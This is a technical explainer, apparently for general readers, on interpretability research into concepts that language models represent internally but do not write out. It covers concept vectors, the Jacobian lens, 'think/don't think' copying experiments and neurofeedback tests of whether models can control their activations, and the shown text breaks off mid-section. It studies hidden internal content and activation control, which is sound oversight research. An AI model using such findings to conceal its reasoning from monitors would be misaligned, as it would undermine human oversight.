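# Concepts a Language Model Represents but Does Not Say

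## What an unspoken concept is and how it is read from a model's activations

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. An unspoken concept is one that researchers can find in the activations but that never appears in the text the model writes. Research on unspoken concepts is part of interpretability, the field that tries to establish what the numbers inside a neural network represent and do.

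Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, give a simple case in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write out the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. The model copied the sentence. The researchers also examined its activations with a tool that lists the words an activation makes the model more likely to write, and partway through "crookedly" the top word was "orange".

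The fruit is a held concept, an unspoken concept that the model was instructed to think about. Other unspoken concepts arise without any such instruction. For example, to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider before it can answer 8. "Spider" appears in the activations although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word.

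Most of the evidence on unspoken concepts comes from that paper and an earlier one by a single Anthropic researcher, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025). The two papers use different methods to read concepts, and what counts as a finding depends a good deal on the method.

### From text to vectors and back

Claude is a transformer, like nearly all current language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words; "crookedly" comes apart into "cr", "ook" and "edly". At each token position the model keeps a vector, an ordered list of what is usually several thousand numbers. This vector is the residual stream. It starts out as little more than the identity of its token and then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer reads it, computes something and adds the result:

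$$h_{\ell+1,t} = h_{\ell,t} + \text{update}_{\ell,t}$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. Part of the update comes from attention, which uses earlier positions, so the vector at "ook" can include information from the instruction about fruit. The rest comes from the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately.

To predict the next token from the last layer's vector, the model rescales the vector (normalisation) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, a fixed table of numbers with one row per token in the vocabulary. This gives one score per token. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. At "ook", the most probable next token is "edly".

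Only the final vector goes through this step, so the model can represent concepts in earlier layers without saying them. In the middle layers, the vector at "ook" can represent the instruction, the grammar of the sentence and a fruit, as long as "edly" scores highest by the end. Later positions can also read those middle-layer vectors through attention, so a concept that doesn't affect the next token may still affect one twenty tokens later.

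Researchers usually treat a concept as a direction in the space of possible vectors, and assume that the further an activation extends in that direction, the more strongly it represents the concept. This approximation has held up in many experiments. Models seem to represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so the directions overlap, and an activation never separates neatly into individual concepts.

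### Encoded, reportable, used

Finding a concept in an activation does not settle what it is doing there. Three properties need separate names.

A concept is *encoded* if someone can recover it from the model's activations. The usual test is a probe, a simple classifier or direction trained on examples with and without the concept. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it.

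A concept is *reportable* if the activations hold it in a form that the model can put into words when asked. This is a stronger condition than being represented, because a model can hold information in a form that helps it choose the next word but does not help it answer a question about that information.

A concept is *used* for an answer if changing the concept changes the answer. Researchers test this by removing the concept from the activations or replacing it with another, letting the model continue its computation, and comparing the new answer with the original. If the answer stays the same, the concept is not needed for that answer.

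A model can use information without representing it in a reportable form, and it can have a reportable representation that it does not use for the task at hand. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. The model supplied one ("unacceptable"), so it had evidently encoded the part of speech and used it. But "adjective" did not appear among the words their instrument listed until they asked the model which part of speech was coming. When the model continued a Spanish passage, "Spanish" was on the list, yet the continuation stayed in Spanish after they replaced that representation with the one for "French". The model must have used information about the language somewhere to write Spanish, but it did not use the reportable representation for that task. Claims about use therefore have to name a representation as well as a fact.

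For the citrus fruits, the appearance of "orange" is evidence that the model encoded the concept and, given how the instrument works, that it did so in a form it could report. It is not evidence about whether the model used the concept.

### Similarity to a concept vector

The older and simpler way to read a concept is to build a vector for it and measure how closely an activation lines up with that vector. Lindsey did this for 50 randomly chosen words. For each word $w$ he gave the model the prompt "Tell me about {word}." and recorded the residual stream on the last token before the reply. Then he subtracted the average of the same recording for other words:

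$$c_w = h(w) - \operatorname{mean}_{w' \neq w}\, h(w')$$

All the prompts have a lot in common. Each is a request, each asks for information, and in each a reply is about to begin. The subtraction cancels most of that and leaves what is particular to the word. The strength of the concept in some other activation $h$ is then the cosine similarity,

$$\cos(h, c_w) = \frac{h \cdot c_w}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert c_w\rVert},$$

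which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Lindsey computed it on each token of a sentence that the model was copying under an instruction to think about, say, aquariums. As a baseline he used the similarity to the vectors of unrelated words. The baseline is needed because, in a space of thousands of dimensions, two arbitrary directions are close to perpendicular. A small positive cosine can therefore be meaningful, but nobody can tell from the number alone.

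Adding enough of one of these vectors to a model's activations pushes its replies towards the corresponding word, which is a reason to believe that the vector represents that word. It is less clear whether the vector represents anything else, and Lindsey lists this among the limitations of his work. He recorded the activations when the model was about to talk about the word, so the vector may combine the concept with the preparation for talking about it.

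The method also requires researchers to guess in advance which concept to look for. With a vector for "aquarium", a researcher can measure how strongly an activation represents aquariums. If it mostly represents something else, the score is low, and the researcher doesn't learn what the other concept is.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, works without such a guess. It takes any activation and ranks every word in the vocabulary by how strongly the activation disposes the model to write that word, now or later.

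Suppose a researcher nudges the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ by a small vector $\delta$. The remaining layers pass the nudge along, and the final vector at position $t'$ (the same position or a later one) shifts a little. For small nudges the shift is approximately linear:

$$\Delta h_{\text{final},t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta$$

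The matrix of derivatives is called a Jacobian. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the $i$-th number of the final vector changes with the $j$-th number of the earlier vector.

A Jacobian computed on one prompt mixes a direction's general tendency to bring out certain words with whatever that particular prompt happens to do with the direction. Gurnee and colleagues wanted the general tendency alone, so they averaged:

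$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The average runs over positions, over all positions from there to the end of the text, and over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, which they drew from text resembling the model's training data. (In practice their default for Sonnet 4.5 stops one layer short of the end, because including the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier.) This gives one square matrix per layer. They compute it once and can then apply it to any activation, by multiplying and handing the result to the model's own final step:

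$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

In effect, a single matrix replaces all the remaining layers. The output is a score for every token, and researchers read the highest-scoring ones.

The construction also assigns each token a direction at each layer, called its J-lens vector, which is the token's row in the matrix $W_U J_\ell$. Without normalisation, a token's score is the inner product of its J-lens vector with the activation. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) includes the learned scaling from the model's normalisation, a diagonal matrix $\Gamma$, and gets the direction $d_\ell(w) = J_\ell^\top \Gamma^\top u_w$, where $u_w$ is the row of $W_U$ for token $w$.

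A toy case shows the arithmetic. Take a residual stream with two dimensions and a vocabulary of three words, "orange", "wall" and "the", whose rows in $W_U$ are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. In the final layer, then, the first coordinate favours "orange" and the second favours "wall". Let a middle layer store the two the other way round, and let two prompts give these Jacobians:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad \begin{pmatrix}0&2\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad\text{with average } J=\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

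In both prompts, increasing the middle layer's second coordinate by one unit raises the final "orange" coordinate by 2. The same increase changes the "wall" coordinate by $+1$ in one prompt and $-1$ in the other, so this context-dependent effect cancels when we average over the two prompts.

For the activation $h=(1,2)$, multiplying by $J$ gives $Jh=(4,1)$. Dividing by the root mean square, $\sqrt{(16+1)/2}\approx 2.92$, normalises this to $(1.37, 0.34)$. The scores are 1.37 for "orange", 0.34 for "wall" and $-1.71$ for "the", which softmax converts to about 71%, 25% and 3%. Decoding $h$ directly, without $J$, gives 64% for "wall" and 34% for "orange". The direct reading is wrong because it applies the final layer's coordinates to a layer that uses different ones.

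One might object that a derivative describes small changes, while the lens multiplies it by an entire activation. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) offers a partial justification, which relies on a relative of Stein's lemma. The lemma states that for a Gaussian variable $x$ with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(x)] = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[g(x)(x-\mu)].$$

The right-hand side is the slope of the best least-squares line through $g$. So if activations were Gaussian, averaging the derivative over many contexts would give the best linear readout. Activations are not Gaussian, and the same paper works out how the lens deviates from the optimum because of this and because the network is nonlinear. The lens is an approximation with a known rationale, and an intervention is still needed to test whether a word on its list matters in a particular prompt.

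### Two related lenses

The J-lens refines an older tool, the logit lens, which sends a middle-layer vector straight through the final step. This is equivalent to setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix, as in the mistaken reading of the toy case. The logit lens works well in late layers, where the coordinates have nearly reached their final form, and gets worse in earlier layers. Gurnee and colleagues compared the two lenses on a prompt where Sonnet 4.5 had to work out "Mars" to answer "red". With the J-lens they could follow "color", "Mars" and "red" in turn, while below layer 58 (58% of the way through the model) the logit lens produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

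People outside Anthropic have seen the same difference in open models. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports a test of Qwen3.6-27B on a passage about the thud of a boot connecting with a sphere. At one middle layer, "football" and "soccer" were at the top of the J-lens readout, with scores of 0.54 and 0.23, while the logit lens returned fragments with scores near zero. *J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, describes a small reproduction on Google's Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. For a prompt about the animal that spins webs, the J-lens ranked "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24. The word appeared in the logit lens readout only after layer 26.

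The tuned lens also inserts a matrix at each layer, plus a constant offset, but learns both by training to match the model's own next-token prediction. This is the wrong target for finding unspoken concepts, because it trains the lens to produce the model's output from the earliest layer possible. On the Mars prompt, the tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards. "Mars" appeared lower in its list at some layers, below guesses at the answer. In roughly the first third of the model, nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the constant offset, which is the same for every input.

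Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the input nor the predicted output. The J-lens recovered the intermediates best on all six, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. The tuned lens came last, recovering almost nothing where the next token was only a full stop or a line break. The J-lens was also the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token through most of the network, as expected, since it was built for a different purpose. Gurnee and colleagues developed the J-lens and chose the prompts themselves, so the size of its lead deserves some caution. But the logit lens picks up much of the same content in the later layers, so the unspoken words are hard to explain as a quirk of the averaged Jacobian.

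### The J-space and the layers where it has content

A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so J-lens vectors can add up to practically any activation in many ways. In the toy case, the J-lens vectors are $(0,2)$ for "orange", $(1,0)$ for "wall" and $(-1,-2)$ for "the". The activation $(1,2)$ is the sum of one "orange" and one "wall", but also of two "orange", two "wall" and one "the". Saying that an activation consists of J-lens vectors is therefore meaningless unless the number of vectors is limited.

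Gurnee and colleagues do this by defining the J-space as the set of activations that one can write as

$$h = \sum_{w \in S} a_w v_w,\qquad a_w \ge 0,\quad |S| \le k,$$

where $v_w$ is the J-lens vector of token $w$ and $k$ is usually no more than 25. For any activation, the nearest point in this set is its J-space component, and whatever is left over lies outside the J-space. With $k=1$, the toy activation $(1,2)$ has the J-space component $(0,2)$, pure "orange", which accounts for four fifths of its squared length.

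Gurnee and colleagues reconstructed real activations by adding J-lens vectors until the next one helped less than a random direction would. In the middle layers, the median stopping point was about 25 vectors. Together, those vectors never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions explained. According to *J-Space*, this does not mean that the J-space takes up 10% of the dimensions, and variance does not convert into an amount of information.

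Twenty-five vectors do not necessarily represent 25 ideas, because several vectors can serve one idea. After the model had read only the word "shark", the readout already contained "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, puts the capacity at "a few dozen concepts", but that figure is based on a count of vectors. For unrelated ideas, a handful is a better estimate. When Gurnee and colleagues gave the model long lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were among the top 25 at any moment, and only one or two at a single layer.

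Much of the remaining activity seems to be grammar and bookkeeping. The evidence comes from a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that breaks activations down into a large dictionary of features. After setting aside features that simply promote the next token, Gurnee and colleagues found that only about 15% lined up with a few J-lens vectors, even at the layer with the highest share. The features that did not line up included one for the first digit of a page range in a citation and one for the variable in a loop that counts down. The percentage is rough because such dictionaries are imperfect.

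The J-space is small, and most of a concept vector can lie outside it. When Gurnee and colleagues built vectors with nearly the same recipe as Lindsey's, the median vector had only 6 to 7% of its variance in the J-space. A high cosine similarity between a model's activations and a concept vector is good evidence that the model encodes the concept, but by itself it is weak evidence that the concept is in reportable form, since the parts of the vector outside the J-space could produce most of the similarity.

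The readouts also depend on the layer. Gurnee and colleagues number the layers of Sonnet 4.5 by percentage depth, from 0 to 100. Up to about layer 38, the readouts are mostly noise. From about 38 to 92, in the "workspace" layers, they show abstract concepts, and the same concept tends to persist over neighbouring tokens. In the remaining "motor" layers, the readouts shift to the next token, so at "ook", for example, "edly" replaces "orange".

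They located these boundaries mainly with statistics computed from the J-lens, so the bands might reflect the lens more than the model. One experiment did not use the lens. They replaced the input vector of a country's name with a blend of two countries' vectors, varied the proportions, and tracked where the resulting activation lay on the line between the activations for each country alone. In early layers, it moved smoothly with the blend. From around layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and jumped between them at a threshold. This shows that something in the model itself changes at that depth, though the earlier layers may still contain something reportable.

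### Limits of the lens

The most obvious limit is the vocabulary. A concept without a single-token name has no J-lens vector, so "blackmail" appears as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot", and a reader has to guess the rest. More diffuse concepts may not surface at all. Gurnee and colleagues tried a variant, the template lens, that covers about 12,700 whole words. For each word, they averaged the activations at the end of passages that the word would naturally continue. This variant works much better for long words, but it sometimes skips ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* is one example of continuing research on the problem.

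A readout is also a list without structure, so the lens cannot detect whether the model binds concepts into relations. If "spider", "legs" and "eight" appear on the same list, the model may represent that a spider has eight legs, or it may only have three related words active at once.

Gurnee and colleagues report that most positions in the workspace layers give sensible lists, but some give lists that nobody can interpret. They cannot tell whether these lists reflect noise in the averaging, concepts without a single-token name, or real content that people fail to recognise. They have not measured how often this happens, and readers cannot estimate the rate from the paper because the examples it prints are interpretable ones.

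There are two possible explanations for why the method reads nothing from the first third of the layers. These layers may still be parsing the text and hold nothing the model could report yet. Or they may hold such content in a geometry that the averaged Jacobian, which has to span all the remaining layers, fails to capture. Gurnee and colleagues leave the question open. For all these reasons, a word's absence from the list is much weaker evidence than its presence.

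### The global workspace theory

The word "workspace" comes from global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed and Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux later developed into a neuroscientific account. It describes the human brain as a collection of specialised processes that run in parallel, mostly in isolation and outside awareness. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace from which many of those processes can read. A person can then report it, keep it in mind and reason with it. The workspace holds little at a time, so contents compete for entry. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space approximates this function in a language model. It is a small set of representations that the model can report, control and reason with, alongside a much larger volume of processing that it cannot. They do not claim that the model reproduces the brain's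 architecture. The theory relies on signals that loop back through the brain, whereas a transformer's layers run once, in order, for each token. Conscious access in this sense concerns what a system can do with information. Whether a language model has subjective experience is a separate question, on which they take no position.

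## Experiments that measure a concept's strength while a model writes something else

A concept vector can show whether an instruction to think about something changes a model's activations, provided the model writes the same text each time. In the last experiment of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey had Claude models copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, and measured how strongly the activations on the sentence represented that word. A prompt from his template could read: "Write 'The painting hung crookedly on the wall.' Think about aquariums while you write the sentence. Don't write anything else." The contrasting prompt replaces "Think about aquariums" with "Don't think about aquariums".

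The model writes the same sentence in both cases, so any difference in the activations on its tokens must come from the instruction.

### Words, sentences and models

Lindsey used 50 short everyday sentences and 50 words, including dust, denim, secrecy and aquariums. He made one vector per word with the recipe already described, using 100 other words to compute the average that the recipe subtracts. He made the baseline vectors from a further 100 words, such as gasoline and gargoyles. He computed the cosine similarity on each token of the copied sentence, at layers spaced roughly evenly through the model.

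He ran his experiments on nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1, and on unreleased variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests. He did not include Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model used in most of the J-lens experiments, because it came out too late.

When Opus 4.1 was told to think about aquariums, the layer about two thirds of the way through the model represented the word strongly on some tokens and much more weakly on others. In 16 randomly chosen pairs of word and sentence, the similarity also jumped at particular tokens with no obvious pattern, and the results varied a good deal from pair to pair. To compare models and layers, Lindsey averaged over tokens, words and sentences, so a moderate average may reflect a concept that is strong in a few places and absent elsewhere.

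### Instructions, incentives and plain statements

When Lindsey told the models to think about the word, all of them represented it above baseline. When he told them not to, the similarity was lower in every model, but in most it stayed above baseline. (Psychologists know a similar difficulty from people who try not to think of a white bear.)

The gap between the two conditions was typically wider in older and less capable models, whereas Opus 4 and 4.1 did best in Lindsey's other experiments. The wider gap does not necessarily mean that the older models have better control, because cosine similarity depends on the geometry of each model's activations and the models differ in many ways besides capability.

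Lindsey also replaced the instruction with incentives, and then with statements that contain the word but no request. The table lists the wordings he tried, with X in place of the word.

| Wording | Opposite wording | Gap between the two in Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Think about X while you write the sentence | Don't think about X … | Clear |
| If you think about X …, you will be rewarded | … you will be punished | Very similar |
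| If you think about X …, I will be happy | … I will be sad | Very similar |
| If you think about X …, I will donate to charity | … to terrorist organizations | Very similar |
| There is such thing as X | There is no such thing as X | Weaker or absent |
| I often think about X | I don't often think about X | Weaker or absent |
| If I think about X …, you will be rewarded | … you will be punished | Weaker or absent |

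The last row is the most informative control. It differs from the reward prompt by one pronoun, which makes the user the one who might think about aquariums. The prompt still contains "aquariums", "think" and "rewarded", yet the gap shrinks or disappears. So the effect depends on whether the prompt gives the model a reason to think about the word, not on whether the word appears in a pleasant or unpleasant context.

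Lindsey speculates that attention could produce this effect. In a transformer, each position has a "key", and attention heads at later positions read more from positions whose keys match their "query". Some heads probably read from earlier words fairly indiscriminately, which would carry a little of "aquariums" into the copied sentence whatever the instruction was. An instruction or a promised reward might add a tag to the keys that makes these heads read more from those positions, and a prohibition or a threat might add one that makes them read less. He suspects that models developed this mechanism to handle requests to talk about a topic, and that instructions to "think about" one reuse it. This account doesn't require a model to observe its own activations, and Lindsey says that the ability may not involve introspection.

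### The signal in the last layers

The gap between "think" and "don't think" typically appears in the second half of the model and narrows towards the end. By the final layer, the similarity has returned to baseline in the newer models, including Opus 4 and 4.1, but is still above baseline in all the Claude 3 models. Lindsey describes the representation as "silent" in the newer models and as something like an impulse to say the word in the older ones.

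A falling cosine can mean two different things. Split an activation into a part of length $a$ along the concept vector and a part of length $r$ perpendicular to it. The similarity is then

$$\cos = \frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2+r^2}}.$$

With $a=1$ and $r=9$, the similarity is about 0.11. If the last layers leave the concept alone but add enough information about the next token to raise $r$ to 30, the similarity drops to 0.033. It drops by the same amount if they weaken the concept to $a=0.3$ and leave $r$ at 9. Lindsey considers the first possibility plausible, since newer models may be more confident about the next token, so that this prediction outweighs everything else.

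The distinction hardly matters for the next token. The model rescales the final vector before computing the scores, so the two vectors become identical if their perpendicular parts point the same way. In both cases the concept has almost no influence on that token, as Lindsey concludes about Opus 4 and 4.1.

The final-layer vector comes from the moment just before the model begins its reply to "Tell me about aquariums". By the final layer, the activation at that position mostly determines the first token of the reply, so similarity to the vector probably measures how inclined the model is to start talking about aquariums. This fits Lindsey's interpretation of the Claude 3 models quite well. It also means that a baseline similarity in the final layer is better evidence that the model isn't about to say the word than that no trace of the concept remains.

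The layer result does not show whether the held concept has any effect. Later positions can still read it from the middle layers, where it is strong. But it has little opportunity to affect a copied sentence, because the correct output is the same whether or not the model represents aquariums. Only an intervention could show whether the concept affects the probabilities of the copied tokens or a later answer.

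### Thinking about a word and having read it

An above-baseline similarity to "aquariums" may partly be an after-effect of reading the word, because "aquariums" occurs in the prompt and the baseline words, such as "gargoyles", do not. This matters most for the "don't think" condition. An above-baseline similarity there doesn't show that the model tried to suppress the concept and failed, because the same measurement would result if the model had made no attempt and some attention heads had carried information about the word forward from the prompt.

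The gap between the two conditions is stronger evidence than the level of similarity in either one. Both prompts contain the word once, in the same position, so reading it cannot by itself explain why the similarity is higher in one of them. Negation is also an unlikely explanation, because the gap is weak or absent between the affirmative and negative versions of the plain statements. Measuring how much of the level is due to reading requires a prompt that mentions the word without asking the model to think about it, and the later experiments with the J-lens include such a control.

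A harder problem, which Lindsey acknowledges, is separating thinking about a word from preparing to write about it. The model might prepare to write about aquariums, as it would for an ordinary request, while a separate process ensures it copies the sentence. Lindsey tried to reduce the problem by adding the instruction "Don't write anything else". This makes it explicit that the word doesn't belong in the output, which removes the reason to prepare, but the model may do so anyway. He also used only a few prompt templates and expects the results to depend on the template, perhaps significantly.

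Evidence from outside Anthropic suggests that the basic effect is common. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) reports that a broader study by Kowalski and colleagues (2026) found that almost every model made a named concept more detectable in its activations when asked to think about it while copying a sentence. When told not to think about the concept, the models in Kowalski and colleagues' study brought it back to the level it would have had if the prompt had never mentioned it, whereas in most of Lindsey's models it stayed above that level.

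### Imagining an object while describing a picture

In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the experiment on a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text. They gave the model a picture of one object, Y, and had it write the fixed sentence "This is a photo of a Y". They also told it to imagine another object, X, told it not to think about X, or gave neither instruction. They don't name the model used in this test, but the layer numbers fit Gemma-3-27B, a 62-layer Google model and the main subject of their study.

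The experiment used 150 concepts that can be pictured, and nearly the same method as Lindsey for building the text vectors. Imagining X raised the similarity to X's vector throughout the second half of the network. At layers 37 to 61, the similarity was higher with the instruction "imagine" than with "do not think about" for 95 to 99% of the concepts.

As a control, they made the same comparison for an unrelated concept, Z. The proportion ranged from 35 to 59%, with no consistent advantage for either instruction. This rules out the possibility that "imagine" simply pushes activations towards concept vectors in general. (At the low end, 35% is further from an even split than chance would usually produce with 150 concepts, so imagining X may slightly weaken other concepts at some layers.)

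Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also built visual vectors, which make it harder to attribute the whole effect to preparation for speech. They averaged the activations at the positions where the model processes a picture of the concept, then subtracted the average over all the pictures. These vectors therefore come from processing a picture of an object rather than from the moment before a reply about it. Measured with them, the concept was still stronger under "imagine" than under "do not think about" for 85 to 93% of the concepts at layers 37 to 53. At layer 37, a concept's visual vector had the matching text vector as its nearest neighbour in only 33% of cases, so the visual result doesn't just repeat the text result. By layer 53 the figure is 67%, so the two kinds of vector are less independent there.

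The percentages are the share of concepts that moved in the expected direction, regardless of how far they moved. The two instructions differ in their verb ("imagine" versus "think") as well as in the negation. The condition without an instruction doesn't mention X, so a rise over that condition includes any effect of reading the word.

### Control through feedback

In all these experiments, the prompt names the concept. Neurofeedback, a method from neuroscience, avoids this. Researchers turn a pattern of brain activity into a score, show the score to the person as it changes, and ask them to raise or lower it. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families.

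They took sentences describing moral and immoral behaviour, averaged a model's activations over the tokens of each sentence, and projected the average onto a chosen direction. Depending on the result, the sentence received the label 0 or 1. The model then saw a series of sentences with their labels, up to 256 of them, and had to imitate one of the two labels. In the "explicit" task it wrote a new sentence itself. In the "implicit" task, which is closer to Lindsey's, the researchers filled in a sentence from the dataset, chosen without regard to the label, and measured the activations on that. They expressed the effect as Cohen's $d$,

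$$d = \frac{\bar{s}_1 - \bar{s}_0}{\bar{\sigma}},$$

where $\bar{s}_1$ and $\bar{s}_0$ are the mean projections when the model imitates label 1 and label 0, and $\bar{\sigma}$ is the average spread of the two sets of projections.

The models shifted their activations towards the requested label in both tasks, but much less in the implicit one, where the effect in early layers was close to zero. The effect was strongest for a direction that separates moral from immoral sentences. Directions without an obvious meaning were harder to control, especially those along which activations vary little. Larger models generally showed larger effects. This was not the case in Lindsey's experiment, but he compared raw similarities, while Ji-An and colleagues divided by the spread.

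They also found that the effect on middle-layer directions fell sharply in the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, and they suggest that this layer actively erases the signal. The drop resembles the one in Opus 4.1, but it is harder to explain as the signal being drowned out, because a projection does not shrink when an activation grows in perpendicular directions. However, $d$ would also fall if the last layer added variation along the measured direction. A direction from a middle layer also may not have the same meaning in the last layer, which uses different coordinates.

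Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, object that neither task shows a model controlling its activations through access to them. In the explicit task, a model can recognise that the sentences with label 1 are the moral ones and write another moral sentence, as an outside reader could. In the implicit task, the model may plan a moral sentence in response to the examples, and the plan may still be present in its activations on the tokens the researchers filled in. Lindsey makes much the same point about this work and concedes that it applies to his own. Aoki and colleagues also say his experiment does not require privileged access, meaning access to something nobody could infer from the text alone.

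This is a serious objection to claims about self-control. It is a weaker objection to the claim that a model represents something it does not write, because a sentence the model plans but never writes is itself unspoken content.

Aoki and colleagues told four Llama and Qwen models to repeat one sentence for 50 turns and to maximise a score, without explaining what it measured. The score came from a probe for sentiment, moral acceptability or truth. With the sentiment probe, for example, more positive activations raised the score in some sessions and lowered it in others. In a third group of sessions, the scores were random. On the sentiment sentences, the probe's output at the middle layer became more positive over the turns in all three groups. Without the comparison between groups, this drift could have been mistaken for the models controlling their activations.

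They then compared the final turns under opposite scoring rules, using both the probe's output and the model's own judgement of the sentence. The difference was statistically significant and in the right direction in 45 of 120 settings, including 19 of 30 for Qwen3-8B and 6 of 30 for the larger Qwen3-32B. All effects were small ($d$ below 0.5). Aoki and colleagues conclude that the models lack reliable control, but note that failure on such a demanding task does not prove that the ability is absent.

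Baldelli and colleagues note that this result is consistent with the objection to Ji-An and colleagues but does not directly establish it. To test the objection, they had a second model write the sentences. This outside writer saw only the text and the scores, which still came from the first model's activations. When models wrote their own sentences, Gemma-4-31B moved its scores by 24 points and Qwen3.5-27B by 11, on a scale where 100 points cover nearly the whole range of ordinary sentences. Outside writers of similar competence moved the scores by about as much. The comparison is therefore no evidence that a model chooses its sentences by consulting its own activations. It also cannot rule out that the first model changes how it processes a sentence, whoever wrote it.

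With the sentence fixed, only a change in how the model processes it can move the score. Baldelli and colleagues ran this version on ten open models with 42 different scores. For each instruction, to maximise or to minimise, they computed $\tau$, the average difference between sessions with real scores and sessions with random ones, and then took

$$\tau^{\max} - \tau^{\min}.$$

Any effect of real feedback that doesn't depend on the instruction cancels out. Seven models showed no control. Three (Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B) showed a small but statistically significant effect of up to 2 points. Telling the models how the score was computed rarely helped.

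In the copying experiments, nearly every model strengthens a concept when the prompt names it, but few models can shift their activations when the prompt gives only a numerical score. The comparison is imperfect because most of the 42 scores measured properties that no ordinary word describes. In Lindsey's modest account, attention carries a word forward from the prompt, and the instruction affects how strongly it does so. The difference still fits this account, because a prompt with only a score contains no such word for attention to carry.

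## Experiments that read the unspoken words while a model copies a sentence

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens, which needs no word chosen beforehand, on a copying task much like Lindsey's. They had Claude models silently think about something, do a sum or count characters, and they read the activations while the visible text was about something else. They were testing for what they call "directed modulation", in which an instruction changes what is in the J-space.

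### Three silent tasks

In the citrus fruit example, Gurnee and colleagues read Sonnet 4.5's activations layer by layer at "ook" in "crookedly". "Orange" ranked first over a range of layers, and "lemon" was sometimes near the top. At intermediate layers the top words were "fruit", "thoughts", "imagine", "thinking", "focused" and "imagery". Gurnee and colleagues interpret these words as representing the act of imagining as well as what the model imagines. But the prompt included an instruction to concentrate on something, so words like "thinking" and "focused" may just be left over from reading it.

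The prompt contained "citrus fruits" but neither "orange" nor "lemon", so these two words are not repeated from the prompt. They could still be associations with "citrus fruits", just as "shark" brings up "whale". The readout therefore doesn't show that the model chose an orange to think about.

The calculation is harder to explain by association. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to focus on evaluating 3² − 2 while it copied the same sentence about the painting. At "ook", the lens gave "arithmetic" and "math" in the earlier layers, then "nine", and then "seven" in deeper layers. "Answer" and "equals" also appeared. Nine is the value of 3², so it matters only as a step towards seven.

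The model may have worked out nine and then seven at "ook", or earlier, while reading the expression in the prompt. The order of the two numbers fits both explanations, because attention at a given layer of a transformer can only collect what earlier positions hold at that same layer. A later token that only copied the results would therefore also receive "nine" in an earlier layer than "seven". In either case, the activations at "ook" held the steps of a calculation unrelated to the sentence.

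In both examples, "edly", the rest of the word, becomes dominant in the last few layers, after the boundary at about layer 92. The vector for "ook" can represent both the fruit and the end of the word because they dominate at different depths.

In the counting task, the model had to read a passage of several lines and silently count the characters in each. Here Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to the text the model was reading, at the line break after a 40-character line. In the intermediate layers, the readout went from "lines", "sentence" and "length" to "forty". It also contained 39, 41, 43, "thirty" and "fifty". The model may have had only an estimate, or neighbouring numbers may have such similar J-lens vectors that one brings up the others.

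Unspoken words also appear in tasks other than copying. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply". While it wrote the five numbers, the lens listed "thoughts", "AI", "claude" and "consciousness", which fit the instruction to introspect. The lens also listed "halfway" and "done", although nobody had asked the model to track its progress and neither word appears in the prompt or the reply.

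### How often the target appears

Those were single prompts, chosen as illustrations. For a systematic test, Gurnee and colleagues ran many trials of each task on models of three sizes (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5). In each trial they looked for a target, such as a member of a category or the answer to a sum.

For categories and sums, a trial counted as a hit if the target ranked first among all tokens in the vocabulary in the lens at any layer and any position. This rule is strict about rank but lenient about where the target ranks first. With readings at 25 layers, a copied sentence of ten tokens gives the target 250 chances to produce a hit.

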